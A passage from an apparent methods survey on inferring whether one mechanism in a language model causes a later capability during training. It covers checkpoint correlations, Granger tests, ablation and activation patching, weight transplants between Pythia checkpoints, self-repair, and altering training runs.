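The scores for A and B have a correlation of about 0.99. If the seven checkpoints were independent samples, a correlation that high would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But each score has a correlation of at least 0.99 with the checkpoint number, so A would correlate almost as well with anything else that rose steadily over the same period. The changes in A and B from one checkpoint to the next have a correlation of 0. B gained an average of 10 points both in the steps where A gained 15 and in those where A gained 5.

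Checkpoints are not independent samples, because the model at step 20,000 is the model at step 19,000 after another 1,000 updates and keeps nearly everything it had learned. If a score happens to jump at one checkpoint, it usually stays high at later ones, so a single event can affect dozens of data points. Testing all 154 Pythia checkpoints instead of seven would date the changes more precisely, but the results would still come from only one run.

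Economists have long known about this problem. Many economic measures, such as GDP, drift over time instead of varying around a fixed level. The Nobel Prize website's page *Clive W.J. Granger* credits Granger with showing that methods designed for series that don't drift can give completely misleading results for series that do.

Comparing changes instead of levels, which statisticians call differencing, removes a steady trend, but it has several weaknesses:

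- It leaves little data. With only six pairs of changes, a measured correlation of 0 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8, so the table doesn't show that A and B are unrelated.
- It magnifies noise. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has an error of about $1.4\sigma$.
- It can miss a delayed effect. If M takes two checkpoints to improve C, changes at the same checkpoint may be unrelated.
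- It does not remove a sudden shared change. Suppose two scores usually change by one or two points in an unrelated way, but both rise by 20 when the loss falls steeply. That one event is enough to give their changes a correlation of about 0.99.

The last weakness matters most here, since several of the best-known mechanisms form during a steep fall in the loss.

### Comparing seeds and matching on loss

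Runs with different seeds are independent samples of the results that one training recipe can produce. Each run provides one date for M and one for C, so the researcher can check whether C came earlier in the runs where M came earlier. Sometimes the dates vary too little to tell, as with the *PolyPythias* runs that all changed state at the same checkpoint.

When the dates do vary, some seeds may just be learning everything faster. Suppose M appears at steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 in three runs, and C at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000. If the loss also fell to 3.5 at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, differences in the general speed of learning would explain these dates as well as a link between M and C would.

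The researcher can then match the runs on loss, comparing models at the same loss instead of the same step. Suppose two runs reach a loss of 3.0, one at step 4,000 with an M score of 0.6 and the other at step 5,000 with an M score of 0.2. If both answer 40% of the test questions for C correctly, the difference in M had no visible effect on C. If the first answers 40% correctly and the second 10%, general progress as measured by the loss can't explain the gap.

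Matching on loss can also mislead, because M and C may themselves reduce the loss. If M does, a model with little M can reach the same loss as one with more M only by being better at something else. If that is C, matching would make M seem to hinder C even if the two were unrelated. Matching may also hide a real effect. If M improves C and this is the main reason the loss falls, comparing only models with the same loss removes most of the difference the researcher was looking for. It therefore helps to report the result both with and without matching, and to use a loss measured on text that has little to do with either M or C.

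As Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size from 4 to 512, the final loss fell until the batch size reached 64 and then rose, while induction heads generally formed earlier. Some models trained with small batches should therefore have the same final loss as others trained with large batches, but with induction heads that formed at a different step. Such pairs could be useful for matched comparisons, but the researchers did not test whether they differ in in-context learning.

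### Granger's test and mechanisms nobody measured

A more formal approach is to ask whether the past values of one measurement help to predict another. This is the idea of Granger's test, which economists and neuroscientists use widely. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives the definition. Let $H$ be everything measured before checkpoint $t$, and let $H_{-M}$ be the same information without the past values of M. M "Granger-causes" C if

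$$\operatorname{var}\big[C_t - P(C_t \mid H)\big] < \operatorname{var}\big[C_t - P(C_t \mid H_{-M})\big],$$

where $P$ is the best prediction of C from the information given. In other words, the prediction errors are smaller when the forecaster knows M's history.

This is a better test than a simple correlation. If C's own history predicts its next score and adding M's history doesn't improve the prediction, M fails, however closely the two curves resemble each other. A and B in the table would probably fail for this reason. But M can pass without affecting C. Granger acknowledged this in 1988, as *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) notes.

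A hidden cause that affects M sooner than C is enough to make M appear to cause C. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) gives an example in which a third series affects one series after two time steps and another after four. If nothing else affected them, the first series would predict the second perfectly, two steps ahead, though neither influences the other. In a training run, the third series could be a general improvement in the model's representations that helps a simple mechanism almost at once and a complex capability later.

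Elvira describes two ways a missing measurement can mislead, each corresponding to an explanation of M and C. In the first, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If doctors record only heart rate and blood pressure, one may seem to drive the other, but in this simplified example, changing heart rate would not change blood pressure. Similarly, a hidden mechanism X might both produce C and encourage M to form, so suppressing M would not affect C.

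In the second case, M leads to an unmeasured mechanism X, which leads to C. Granger's test then indicates a direct link from M to C. The link is indirect, but M does affect C, and suppressing M would prevent or delay C. A researcher who finds an unmeasured mechanism therefore hasn't refuted the claim that M gave rise to C, and still has to find out whether X depends on M.

The best way to avoid missing a hidden mechanism is to measure more of the network. For example, the researcher can score how much every head and feed-forward block contributes to C, using a test that doesn't assume how the mechanism works, and look for others that changed at about the same time as M. Such a search should catch components like the induction head that Xu found through ablation, which had never passed the usual test, but it can't prove that nothing is missing.

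Granger's test is hard to apply to checkpoints even without hidden causes. Elvira lists several assumptions behind the standard version, and training runs violate most of them. The statistical behaviour of the series should stay the same over time, but it changes during training. The measurements should be noise-free and cover every step, but test scores are noisy and most collections save one step in a thousand. Skipping steps can create links that don't exist. For example, if M affects X at one step and X affects C at the next, recording only every second step makes M seem to affect C directly. The standard model also needs one coefficient for each pair of series at each delay. With 20 measurements and three delays, that is 1,200 coefficients to estimate from a run that may have only 20 to 150 tested checkpoints.

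A researcher can still check whether M's recent changes improve a forecast of C in runs that they did not use to fit the forecast. If they don't, M is probably not a useful early warning of C. If they do, M may be a cause of C, or it may only track something else that causes C.

### M may simply be easier to learn

Neural networks tend to learn simple and common patterns before complex and rare ones. Suppose a model learns M and C independently, and each score rises as $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, where $t$ is the training step and $\tau$ is larger for capabilities that take longer to learn. If $\tau$ is 1,000 for M and 5,000 for C, M reaches a score of 0.5 at about step 700 and C at about step 3,500. M would come first with almost every seed. The earlier calculation, that a coin toss would put M first in all five runs only once in 32 times, is therefore evidence against a random order but not against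 independent learning at different speeds.

Difficulty is an obvious explanation for the order in which models learn some things. Aoyama and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which a model predicted sequences of a few symbols whose statistics changed from one sequence to the next. Its predictions were at first close to a uniform guess, then matched how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, and finally matched which symbol had tended to follow which. Counting symbols is simpler than counting pairs, so the second stage would come before the third whether or not the model built the third on the second.

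If M is a prerequisite for C, a delay in M should also delay C. If M is only easier to learn, when C appears should not depend on when M appears. Suppose that M appears at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 in three runs. If C appears at about step 6,000 in all of them, M probably appears first because it is easier to learn. If C appears at steps 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 respectively, it may depend on M, although the runs may also differ in their general speed of learning.

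A more informative check is to make C easier to learn, such as by adding more examples of it to the training text. If C can then appear before M, it did not depend on M. If C still appears only after M, however many examples are added, difficulty is a poor explanation for the order.

### The test for M may respond sooner

The choice of score can also make M seem to come first, as in the earlier example of five-token answers. Aoyama and colleagues saw a similar delay with induction heads. They measured each head's attention to the right token, its direct contribution to the model's output, and how often the whole model completed a repeated sequence correctly. The whole model's accuracy always improved abruptly after the other two measures.

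Some of the delay between the heads forming and the behaviour appearing came from how the researchers scored the behaviour. In one example run, the model's ranking of the correct token improved at about the same time as the heads formed, and accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so if the correct token moves from last place to second among the 50,257 options, accuracy stays at zero.

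A capability C can exist in a weak form long before it passes a test, and the weak form may even help the mechanism M develop. Hill described the same problem with diet and disease, where the early stages of a disease may change what a person eats. If M still appears before C when the researcher scores C by the rank of the correct answer, the choice of test is less likely to explain the order.

The researcher can also estimate how much delay the tests themselves would produce by mixing the outputs of the untrained and finished models in known proportions, then recording the share of the finished model's output at which each test for C first detects a change. If the accuracy test needs 40% and the ranking test needs 5%, the accuracy test will nearly always give C a later date.

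### When a repeated order supports a causal explanation

Observation can't exclude every unknown factor that might have produced both M and C, but Hill argued that such a factor is less plausible when the association is strong. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at 20 to 30 times. Hill reasoned that any other explanation would need a feature of life so closely tied to smoking, and to the amount people smoked, that it should be easy to find. If nobody could find or suggest one, he thought researchers were entitled to dismiss the "armchair critic". He was more cautious about deaths from coronary thrombosis, which were at most twice as common in smokers, because lack of exercise or a poor diet might account for a difference of that size.

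A similar argument can work for training runs. Suppose that across many runs M forms anywhere from step 800 to step 8,000, and C always begins to improve within 300 steps of it. Suppose also that runs with more of M reach a higher level of C, while unrelated abilities and the overall loss do not follow M's timing. If M were just easier to learn, C would not keep following it so closely, so that explanation fails. A shared cause would have to shift the timing of both M and C by nearly the same amount in every run without shifting anything else. A hidden mechanism would have to form together with M in every run, and we could then reasonably ask whether it is part of M.

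How much a repeated order proves depends on what varies between the runs. Hill warned that repeating the same study may repeat the same mistake. He cited another researcher's criticism of comparing how often ulcer and hernia surgery patients had recently suffered a domestic crisis. Someone with a perforated ulcer has to go to hospital at once, but someone with a hernia might postpone the operation after a crisis at home. Ulcer patients would then report more crises even if crises did not cause ulcers, and every hospital that repeated the study would find the same thing. Hill gave more weight to similar results reached in quite different ways.

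The eight sizes of Pythia share their text, batch size and context size, so induction heads should appear at about the same step in all eight, and anything else that the training setup controls in the same way will appear a consistent number of steps before or after them. Finding the same order in all eight is good evidence that the order does not depend on model size, but as evidence that M caused C, it is closer to one observation than to eight. The same order across different datasets, batch sizes, learning-rate schedules and architectures would be much more convincing.

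Hill also thought that evidence from a single group could sometimes be enough to infer a cause. Among about 1,000 nickel refinery workers and pensioners in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when about one death was expected from national rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one death was expected. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, before anyone knew of the danger, and none of the men who started work there afterwards developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to conclude that the refinery had posed a grave industrial hazard.

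His confidence came partly from the size of the effect and partly from the change in 1923, which was close to an experiment. Open model collections sometimes contain similar changes, such as a run in which the developers switched the data halfway through. If M then disappeared or failed to form, and only C got worse, the case for M would be much stronger than if any number of runs had shown the same order.

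It is therefore reasonable to accept a causal explanation based on order as a working conclusion when the gap between M and C stays narrow even though the times at which they appear vary widely, the runs differ in the factors that might determine those times, and nobody can name another explanation that fits as well. This kind of inference matters most for models that are too expensive to train again. If a model takes only a day to train, the researcher can retrain it with M suppressed and see what happens to C.

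## Ablating and transplanting parts of the model at several checkpoints

Few researchers can afford to train a large model again with a mechanism suppressed, but anyone with its checkpoints can intervene on them. Ablating M at each checkpoint shows when the model relied on it, which the dates of M and C can't. As with the bracket heads, this can distinguish a vestige from a by-product.

These experiments take little compute because each one only requires running a saved model. Like ablating the finished model, they can't show whether M was a prerequisite.

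| Intervention | What replaces the component's normal output | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does performance fall if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over many inputs | Does performance depend on how its output varies between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, chosen at random | Does performance depend on its output matching this input? |
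| Activation patching between prompts | Its output on a closely matched prompt | Does it carry the information that differs between the prompts? |
| Activation patching between checkpoints | Its output on the same prompt at another checkpoint | Would its later output change the earlier model's behaviour? |
| Parameter transplant | The output it computes with another checkpoint's weights | Would what it later learned change the earlier model's behaviour? |

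### What to put in a component's place

Zero is rarely a neutral replacement for a component's output. If a head adds about 5 to some number in the residual stream on every input, the later layers were trained with that 5 present, and removing it can disrupt them even if the head does nothing for the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as too aggressive for this reason. With zero ablation, the researchers had to keep more of the model to preserve its performance.

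Mean ablation keeps a head's average output and removes only the variation from one input to the next. It can therefore miss a head that makes the same useful contribution on every input. Resample ablation gives the later layers a realistic value, but that value comes from a different text.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value does, either by making the model treat the input as a different one or by combining with the rest of its activations in a way it never met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

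$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_a(X), f(X))\big].$$

Here $f(X)$ is the model's normal prediction for input $X$, $f_a(X)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Fixing the component at any constant removes all its information about the input, so if another total ablation does more damage, the extra damage comes from spoofing.

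They tested GPT-2 Small on the name task that Tigges and colleagues studied in Pythia. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured with the usual methods did not come from losing information.

Spoofing can also distort a comparison between checkpoints. If zero-ablating a head does more damage at each successive checkpoint, the model may be relying on it more, or later layers may be adapting more closely to the head's usual output. If the damage also grows under mean or optimal ablation, that is better evidence of growing use. The researcher has to compute the mean or optimal constant separately for each checkpoint, because a value from the finished model may be no better than zero for an early checkpoint.

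### Patching activations between prompts

Ablation removes everything a component carries, whereas activation patching between prompts can change only one piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". Because the prompts are otherwise alike, only components that deal with the landmark should have an effect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language.

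The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Suppose the model answers correctly on a clean prompt and fails on a corrupted one that lacks the information it needs. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the answer. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two attention heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring either brings the answer back. If the answer requires both heads, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

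A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring part of a layer's attention brought back a behaviour, but the model kept that behaviour when the researchers mean-ablated the layer's attention. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that patching results could change a great deal depending on how researchers corrupted the prompt and which metric they used. A researcher who patches at several checkpoints should use the same corruption method and metric at each one, because a change in either may look like a change in the model.

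### Moving activations or weights between checkpoints

To find out why an early checkpoint lacks a capability, a researcher can run an early and a late checkpoint on the same prompt and copy an activation from the late one into the early one. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that this locates where the relevant information takes effect during a forward pass, which need not be where training changed the weights that produce it. For example, if a head in layer 3 learned to find the right name, patching the residual stream after layer 8 could restore the capability even if training had changed nothing in layer 8.

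In a parameter transplant, the researcher instead copies the component's weights into the early model, which computes the component's output from its own activations. This tests what the component learned without also bringing in what the preceding layers computed in the later model.

Patching activations between checkpoints can show which part of an activation matters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, which are in effect two checkpoints of one model. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model within one chosen subspace (a small set of directions) raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along a few directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. Most of the improvement from fine-tuning therefore lay outside the chosen subspace, though the second result does not show what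 the other directions represent.

A patch from another checkpoint can also do harm just because it comes from another model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in a study of arithmetic. To find where a model stores the carried digit, the researchers patched in activations from a problem with the opposite carry. They then subtracted the effect of patching in the other checkpoint's activations on the same problem, which should change only the source model. The patch favoured the digit that the opposite carry implied in only 42.2% of cases, and never produced the whole answer that carry implied. The test covered 15 pairs of problems, so it is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that later training added an easily isolated carry variable.

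### The name task, from below chance to nearly perfect

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used most of these methods together on Pythia models, testing them on the same name-prediction task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), earlier researchers concluded that GPT-2 Small finds the two names, detects the repeated one and predicts the other. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 supply the signal against the repeated name.

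Dahiya and Blondin scored the models by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, so

$$\text{LD} = \ell(\text{Mary}) - \ell(\text{John}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}.$$

At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Its average LD was −0.753, which corresponds to "John" being about twice as likely as "Mary". By the end of training the average was +3.790. General deterioration can't explain the low point, because the loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had similar low points.

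The result shows which of two names the model preferred, not what it would have written. At the low point, the model's most likely next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin also found the dip in all nine further runs they tested. These runs were the same size, came from the PolyPythias collection, and varied the seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. All nine fell below chance, with low points between 14.7% and 36.3% and an average of 27.7%.

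#### Disrupting the second mention

To find which part of the prompt was responsible, they replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with activations from a prompt that had a different name there. They also tried replacing activations at this and other positions with random numbers of the same overall magnitude. The table gives the change in LD for the 160-million-parameter model.

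| Position and replacement | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", activations from a matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John", random numbers | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John", random numbers | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary", random numbers | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first "John", random numbers | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Random numbers worked as well as real activations, so the effect came from destroying the information at the second "John" rather than from supplying another name. This was the only position where the same intervention helped the early model and harmed the finished one.

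A simple explanation for the change of sign is that the patch removes most of the model's preference between the names. Patching the second "John" left LD at +0.200 in the early model and −0.333 in the finished one, so both became nearly indifferent. Removing a preference would raise a negative score and lower a positive one. Disruption doesn't always have this effect, since random numbers at the neighbouring word made the early model's preference worse (last row of the table). The state at the second "John" therefore seems to have been a source of both the early mistake and the later success, but the patch alone can't show how the model used it.

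#### Heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for heads that caused the mistake. They selected 21 of the model's 144 heads whose replacement improved its answers, then tested the whole set on new prompts. They replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over prompts in which no name repeats, because an output patched in from another prompt might carry a rival name and improve the score for that reason alone. LD rose by 0.804 at 160 million parameters, 0.285 at 410 million and 0.381 at 1 billion.

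For comparison, they assembled 200 sets of 21 other heads from the same layers, matched on features such as how much the heads attend to the names and how strongly they write to the output. On the prompts for this test, the selected heads raised LD by 1.092, and the best control set raised it by 0.056. In another 160-million-parameter model, which Dahiya and Blondin trained themselves, the figures were 0.319 and 0.316, so the evidence that these particular heads matter is much weaker there.

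They also tested whether the heads copied the name. They left the prompt alone and changed only the information that the selected heads read at the first "John", substituting the other name. The logit for "John" fell by 2.025 and the logit for the substitute rose by 2.257, so the heads had been passing on whichever name they read at that position.

#### A head that suppresses it

Mean-ablating head 9 in layer 8 damages the finished 160-million-parameter model more than mean-ablating any other head. This head lowers the logit of the repeated name, and at the final position it gives 0.934 of its attention to the second "John". This share was 0.0088 at step 2,000 and 0.849 at step 3,000. The model was beginning to recover over the same 1,000 steps, so the published checkpoints can't show whether the head or the behaviour changed first.

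Tracing one head backwards can mislead, as it would have with the successor heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives another example, from a study of how often models follow a misleading cue. When the researchers selected the head at each checkpoint that attended most to the cue there, its attention correlated at 0.96 with how often the model followed the cue. When they chose one head in the base model and kept it, the correlation was −0.47.

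Dahiya and Blondin have other evidence that suppression was weak early on. In two GPT-2 models, ablating the head that would later do the suppressing changed LD by about −0.002 at step 1,500. Ablating it in the finished models lowered LD by 1.928 and 1.506. The head was different in each run, but both heads went from unused to used during training.

#### Giving the early model the finished head

They then copied the suppressing head's mature weights into the early checkpoint and left everything else as it was. The share of the gap that this closed is

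$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{transplant}} - \text{LD}_{\text{early}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{finished}} - \text{LD}_{\text{early}}}.$$

| Parameters | Early LD | LD after transplant | Finished LD | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

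Transplanting one head was enough to make the model prefer the right name over the wrong one at all three sizes. The last column is the control, in which Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight heads together, chosen at random after excluding the 20 that contributed most to the correct name. The control therefore shows that mature weights don't help in general, but not that the suppressing head is the only one that would help.

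The early head differed from the mature one in more than strength. Multiplying its output by 16 raised LD only from −0.753 to −0.535, and accuracy stayed below chance. Patching in the mature head's activations, instead of its weights, raised LD by 0.583, while doing the same with a head of similar output size raised it by 0.013.

The transplanted head worked reasonably well on the early model's own activations, so the early model must already have supplied much of the information the head needed, and at least part of the delay came from the head itself. Other components account for the rest of the gap. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share from 67.9% to 88.1%.

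The detailed account of copying and suppression applies only to these three Pythia models. Similar reversals appeared in a task about years, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number above 23. In a test of subject-verb agreement, patching the distracting noun had a small positive effect at every checkpoint, so reversals do not occur in every task.

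### When other components compensate

An ablation can have little effect because the rest of the model compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and feed-forward layers that normally dampen the top prediction did so less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. In Singh and colleagues' network, by contrast, several heads were already doing the same job before any ablation.

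Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single heads in Pythia and other models. A head's direct effect (DE) is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct token, before any later component responds. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

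Part of the repair happens because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the output. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is rough. With zero ablation, removing a head that promoted the correct token could even raise that token's logit.

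Self-repair can make a component that the model still uses look like a vestige at later checkpoints. Suppose ablating the bracket heads lowers accuracy by 30 points at step 20,000 but by only 3 points at step 100,000. The model may have stopped using the heads, or it may still use them but have developed a backup. If their direct effect on the correct bracket's logit has also fallen to nearly nothing, the model has more likely stopped using them. If the direct effect is as large as before, a backup is more likely, and ablating the heads together with the components that compensate for their loss should lower accuracy sharply again. This check works only for heads that write to the output themselves, because a head that works through later heads may have almost no direct effect even when the model depends on it.

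The choice of score can hide the same thing. Ablating the suppressing head in the finished 1-billion-parameter model lowered LD from 3.226 to 1.634, but the model still chose the right name on 99.3% of prompts. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the head hardly mattered.

Compensation is usually partial, so ablating an important component still tends to have some effect. Rushing and Nanda also observe anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

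### When ablation damages what the model doesn't use

Ablating a component can also do damage when the model doesn't use it, as with the entangled vestiges that Saphra warned about. Spoofing is one cause of this damage. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) also warns that patching can activate dormant pathways.

When there is entanglement, ablation tends to damage abilities unrelated to C, and the amount of damage tends to depend heavily on the replacement. For example, if zero-ablating the bracket heads lowers accuracy by 30 points on brackets and 25 on spelling, the heads may be doing nothing specific to brackets. If mean ablation lowers both by only 2 points, the zeros probably caused most of the harm.

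Dahiya and Blondin found that the choice of replacement affected their results when they ablated parts of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. At its low point, the model favoured the right name on 29.7% of prompts. Replacing the outputs of some early feed-forward blocks with outputs from matched prompts raised this to 60.3%, while replacing them with their mean raised it to only 46.7%. Both results suggest that those blocks were contributing to the mistake, but only the first replacement raised the model above chance, so Dahiya and Blondin report the two results separately.

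### When a transplant fails

A transplanted component has to work with parts it did not develop alongside. It may take its input from directions of the residual stream that the early model doesn't use yet, or write its result in a form that later layers can't read. Ge and colleagues found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, so this is a real concern for transplants into very early checkpoints.

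*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) studies a transformer trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. For a long time the model mostly copied its input, and then its performance improved suddenly. The researchers put the attention weights from after the improvement into the model from before it, and its errors hardly changed. Forcing every head in the earlier model to spread its attention evenly also left the error on missing entries at 0.2236. They concluded that attention has little effect on the output before the improvement.

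The ablation supports that conclusion about the earlier model. The failed transplant doesn't show that attention was unimportant for the improvement, because the mature heads may need other layers that had not yet developed. A successful transplant, like Dahiya and Blondin's, is easier to interpret because it shows that the rest of the early model was developed enough to use the transplanted part.

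When a transplanted component fails, a researcher can test whether the component or its surroundings caused the failure by also transplanting the components it works with. If the group succeeds where each member fails alone, the failure came from the surroundings. *Same Targets, Different Computation* uses a related design to compare a base model with its fine-tuned descendants. It makes the same change to the late layers twice, once with the base model's early layers feeding into them and once with the descendant's. If the two effects differ, the late layers depend on what the early layers supply.

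The rest of the model can also make a transplant harmful. At 160 million parameters, the eight control heads widened the gap by 4.7%, so the early model did slightly worse with them. A small negative result like this may come from the disruption of mixing checkpoints, so a researcher can't take it as evidence that the heads hinder the capability.

### Reliance at a checkpoint and need during learning

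Dahiya and Blondin say that their analysis explains the low point as harmful copying without enough suppression, but does not explain "why training develops copying first". Suppression may be useful only once copying has made the repeated name a strong candidate, because until then there is little to suppress. Or the training text may lead the model to learn copying early for reasons unrelated to suppression.

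Their interventions can't distinguish between these possibilities. Ablating the copying heads at step 2,000 improved the answers, so the heads were impairing the capability at that point. But if the suppressing head could form only because of them, a model without them might never have learned the task well. The same heads later became helpful in the published 160-million-parameter model, so their effect on behaviour depends on the checkpoint. Transplanting the suppressing head doesn't settle the question either, because it supplies a finished head without showing what training would have needed to produce one.

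Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on Wikipedia text, replacing a share of the sequences with examples of the name task. With no examples, the models never learned the task. With 5% or 15%, accuracy on new names fell below chance, to about 46% in the main runs, and then recovered to about 90%. With 30%, accuracy was already above chance at the first check after training began. Models can therefore learn this task without a visible dip, although a brief one could have occurred before that check. These runs changed how often the task appeared in training but left the copying heads free to form. To find out whether suppression needs copying, a researcher would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether the suppressing head still appears.

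## Changing the training run to see whether the capability follows

Edits to a checkpoint can't show whether the model needed M to learn C, because the rest of the weights still reflect all the earlier training. To find out, a researcher has to train a model in which M forms at a different time or never forms.

### Moving the onset of a mechanism

The simplest experiment compares a normal run with one that suppresses M from the start. If C appears only in the normal run, M may have been a prerequisite, or the suppression may have prevented C in some other way. In a stronger design, researchers move M's onset to several points in training and record whether C's onset moves too.

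C need not move every time, even if M is a prerequisite. Suppose C needs both M and another mechanism N, and the model takes $d$ steps to learn C once it has both. If $t_M$, $t_N$ and $t_C$ are the three onsets, then

$$t_C = \max(t_M, t_N) + d.$$

In the invented runs below, N always appears at step 5,000 and $d$ is 1,000.

| Run | Onset of M | Onset of C if it needs M | Onset of C if it doesn't |
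|---|---|---|---|
| M promoted | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Unchanged | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| M slightly delayed | 4,500 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| M greatly delayed | 9,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| M suppressed throughout | Never | Never | 6,000 |

A researcher who tried only the first three runs would see C appear at step 6,000 each time and might wrongly conclude that C did not depend on M. The best test is therefore to delay M until well after C normally appears. Bringing M forward makes C appear sooner only if M was the last thing the model lacked.

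Researchers usually delay M by suppressing it for a while and then lifting the suppression. If C appears after the release, C may depend on M, or the suppression itself may have been harming C. Researchers can distinguish these explanations when M takes a variable time to form after the release. Suppose M needs 2,000 steps after one release and 8,000 after another. If C depends on M, it should also appear later in the second case. If C was only recovering from the suppression, it should appear after about the same delay in both.

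### Ways to change a run

The table compares the main tools.

| Tool | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty term | Adds a term to the loss that grows with M, or shrinks with it to promote M | Training may reduce the measured quantity without removing M |
| Loss masking | Leaves chosen tokens in the text but ignores the loss on them | Also removes practice at C if C involves the same tokens |
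| Re-weighting data | Makes chosen tokens or examples count for more or less | Changes everything else that those examples teach |
| Clamping | Holds an activation at a chosen value at every training step | Requires knowing exactly what M should compute |
| Branching | Continues training from a saved checkpoint, with and without a change | Can't test anything that happened before the branch |

Loss masking is a special case of re-weighting. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$, the model trains on

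$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i,$$

where every weight $w_i$ is normally 1. A weight of 0 masks the token, and a weight of 4 makes the model learn from it as if it had occurred four times. The HAPAX experiment on induction heads used masking.

Clamping a component to zero throughout training ablates it, as in the networks trained with one second-layer head. Researchers can also clamp a component to its ideal output, so that the model has a finished M from the first training step.

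Branching saves computing time and gives a close comparison, since both copies share the same history up to the branch. One copy should continue unchanged, to check that resuming training does not itself alter C. Branching after M has formed can show whether the model still needs M, but not whether it needed M to start learning C.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues applied this approach to the attention heads in BERT that follow grammatical relations. To score this syntactic attention, they found the word that each head linked most strongly to a given word, in either direction. For each type of relation, such as that between an adjective and its noun, they chose the head whose strongest link was most often to the correct word. The score is the share of words that the chosen heads link correctly.

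The two break points were a spike in this score near step 20,000 and a jump soon afterwards in accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. But among the 25 finished MultiBERTs, models with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. This is weak evidence against a link, because all 25 scored about 0.83 or 0.84 on the grammar test, which left little variation to explain.

The researchers then trained BERT again with an extra term in the loss:

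$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}.$$

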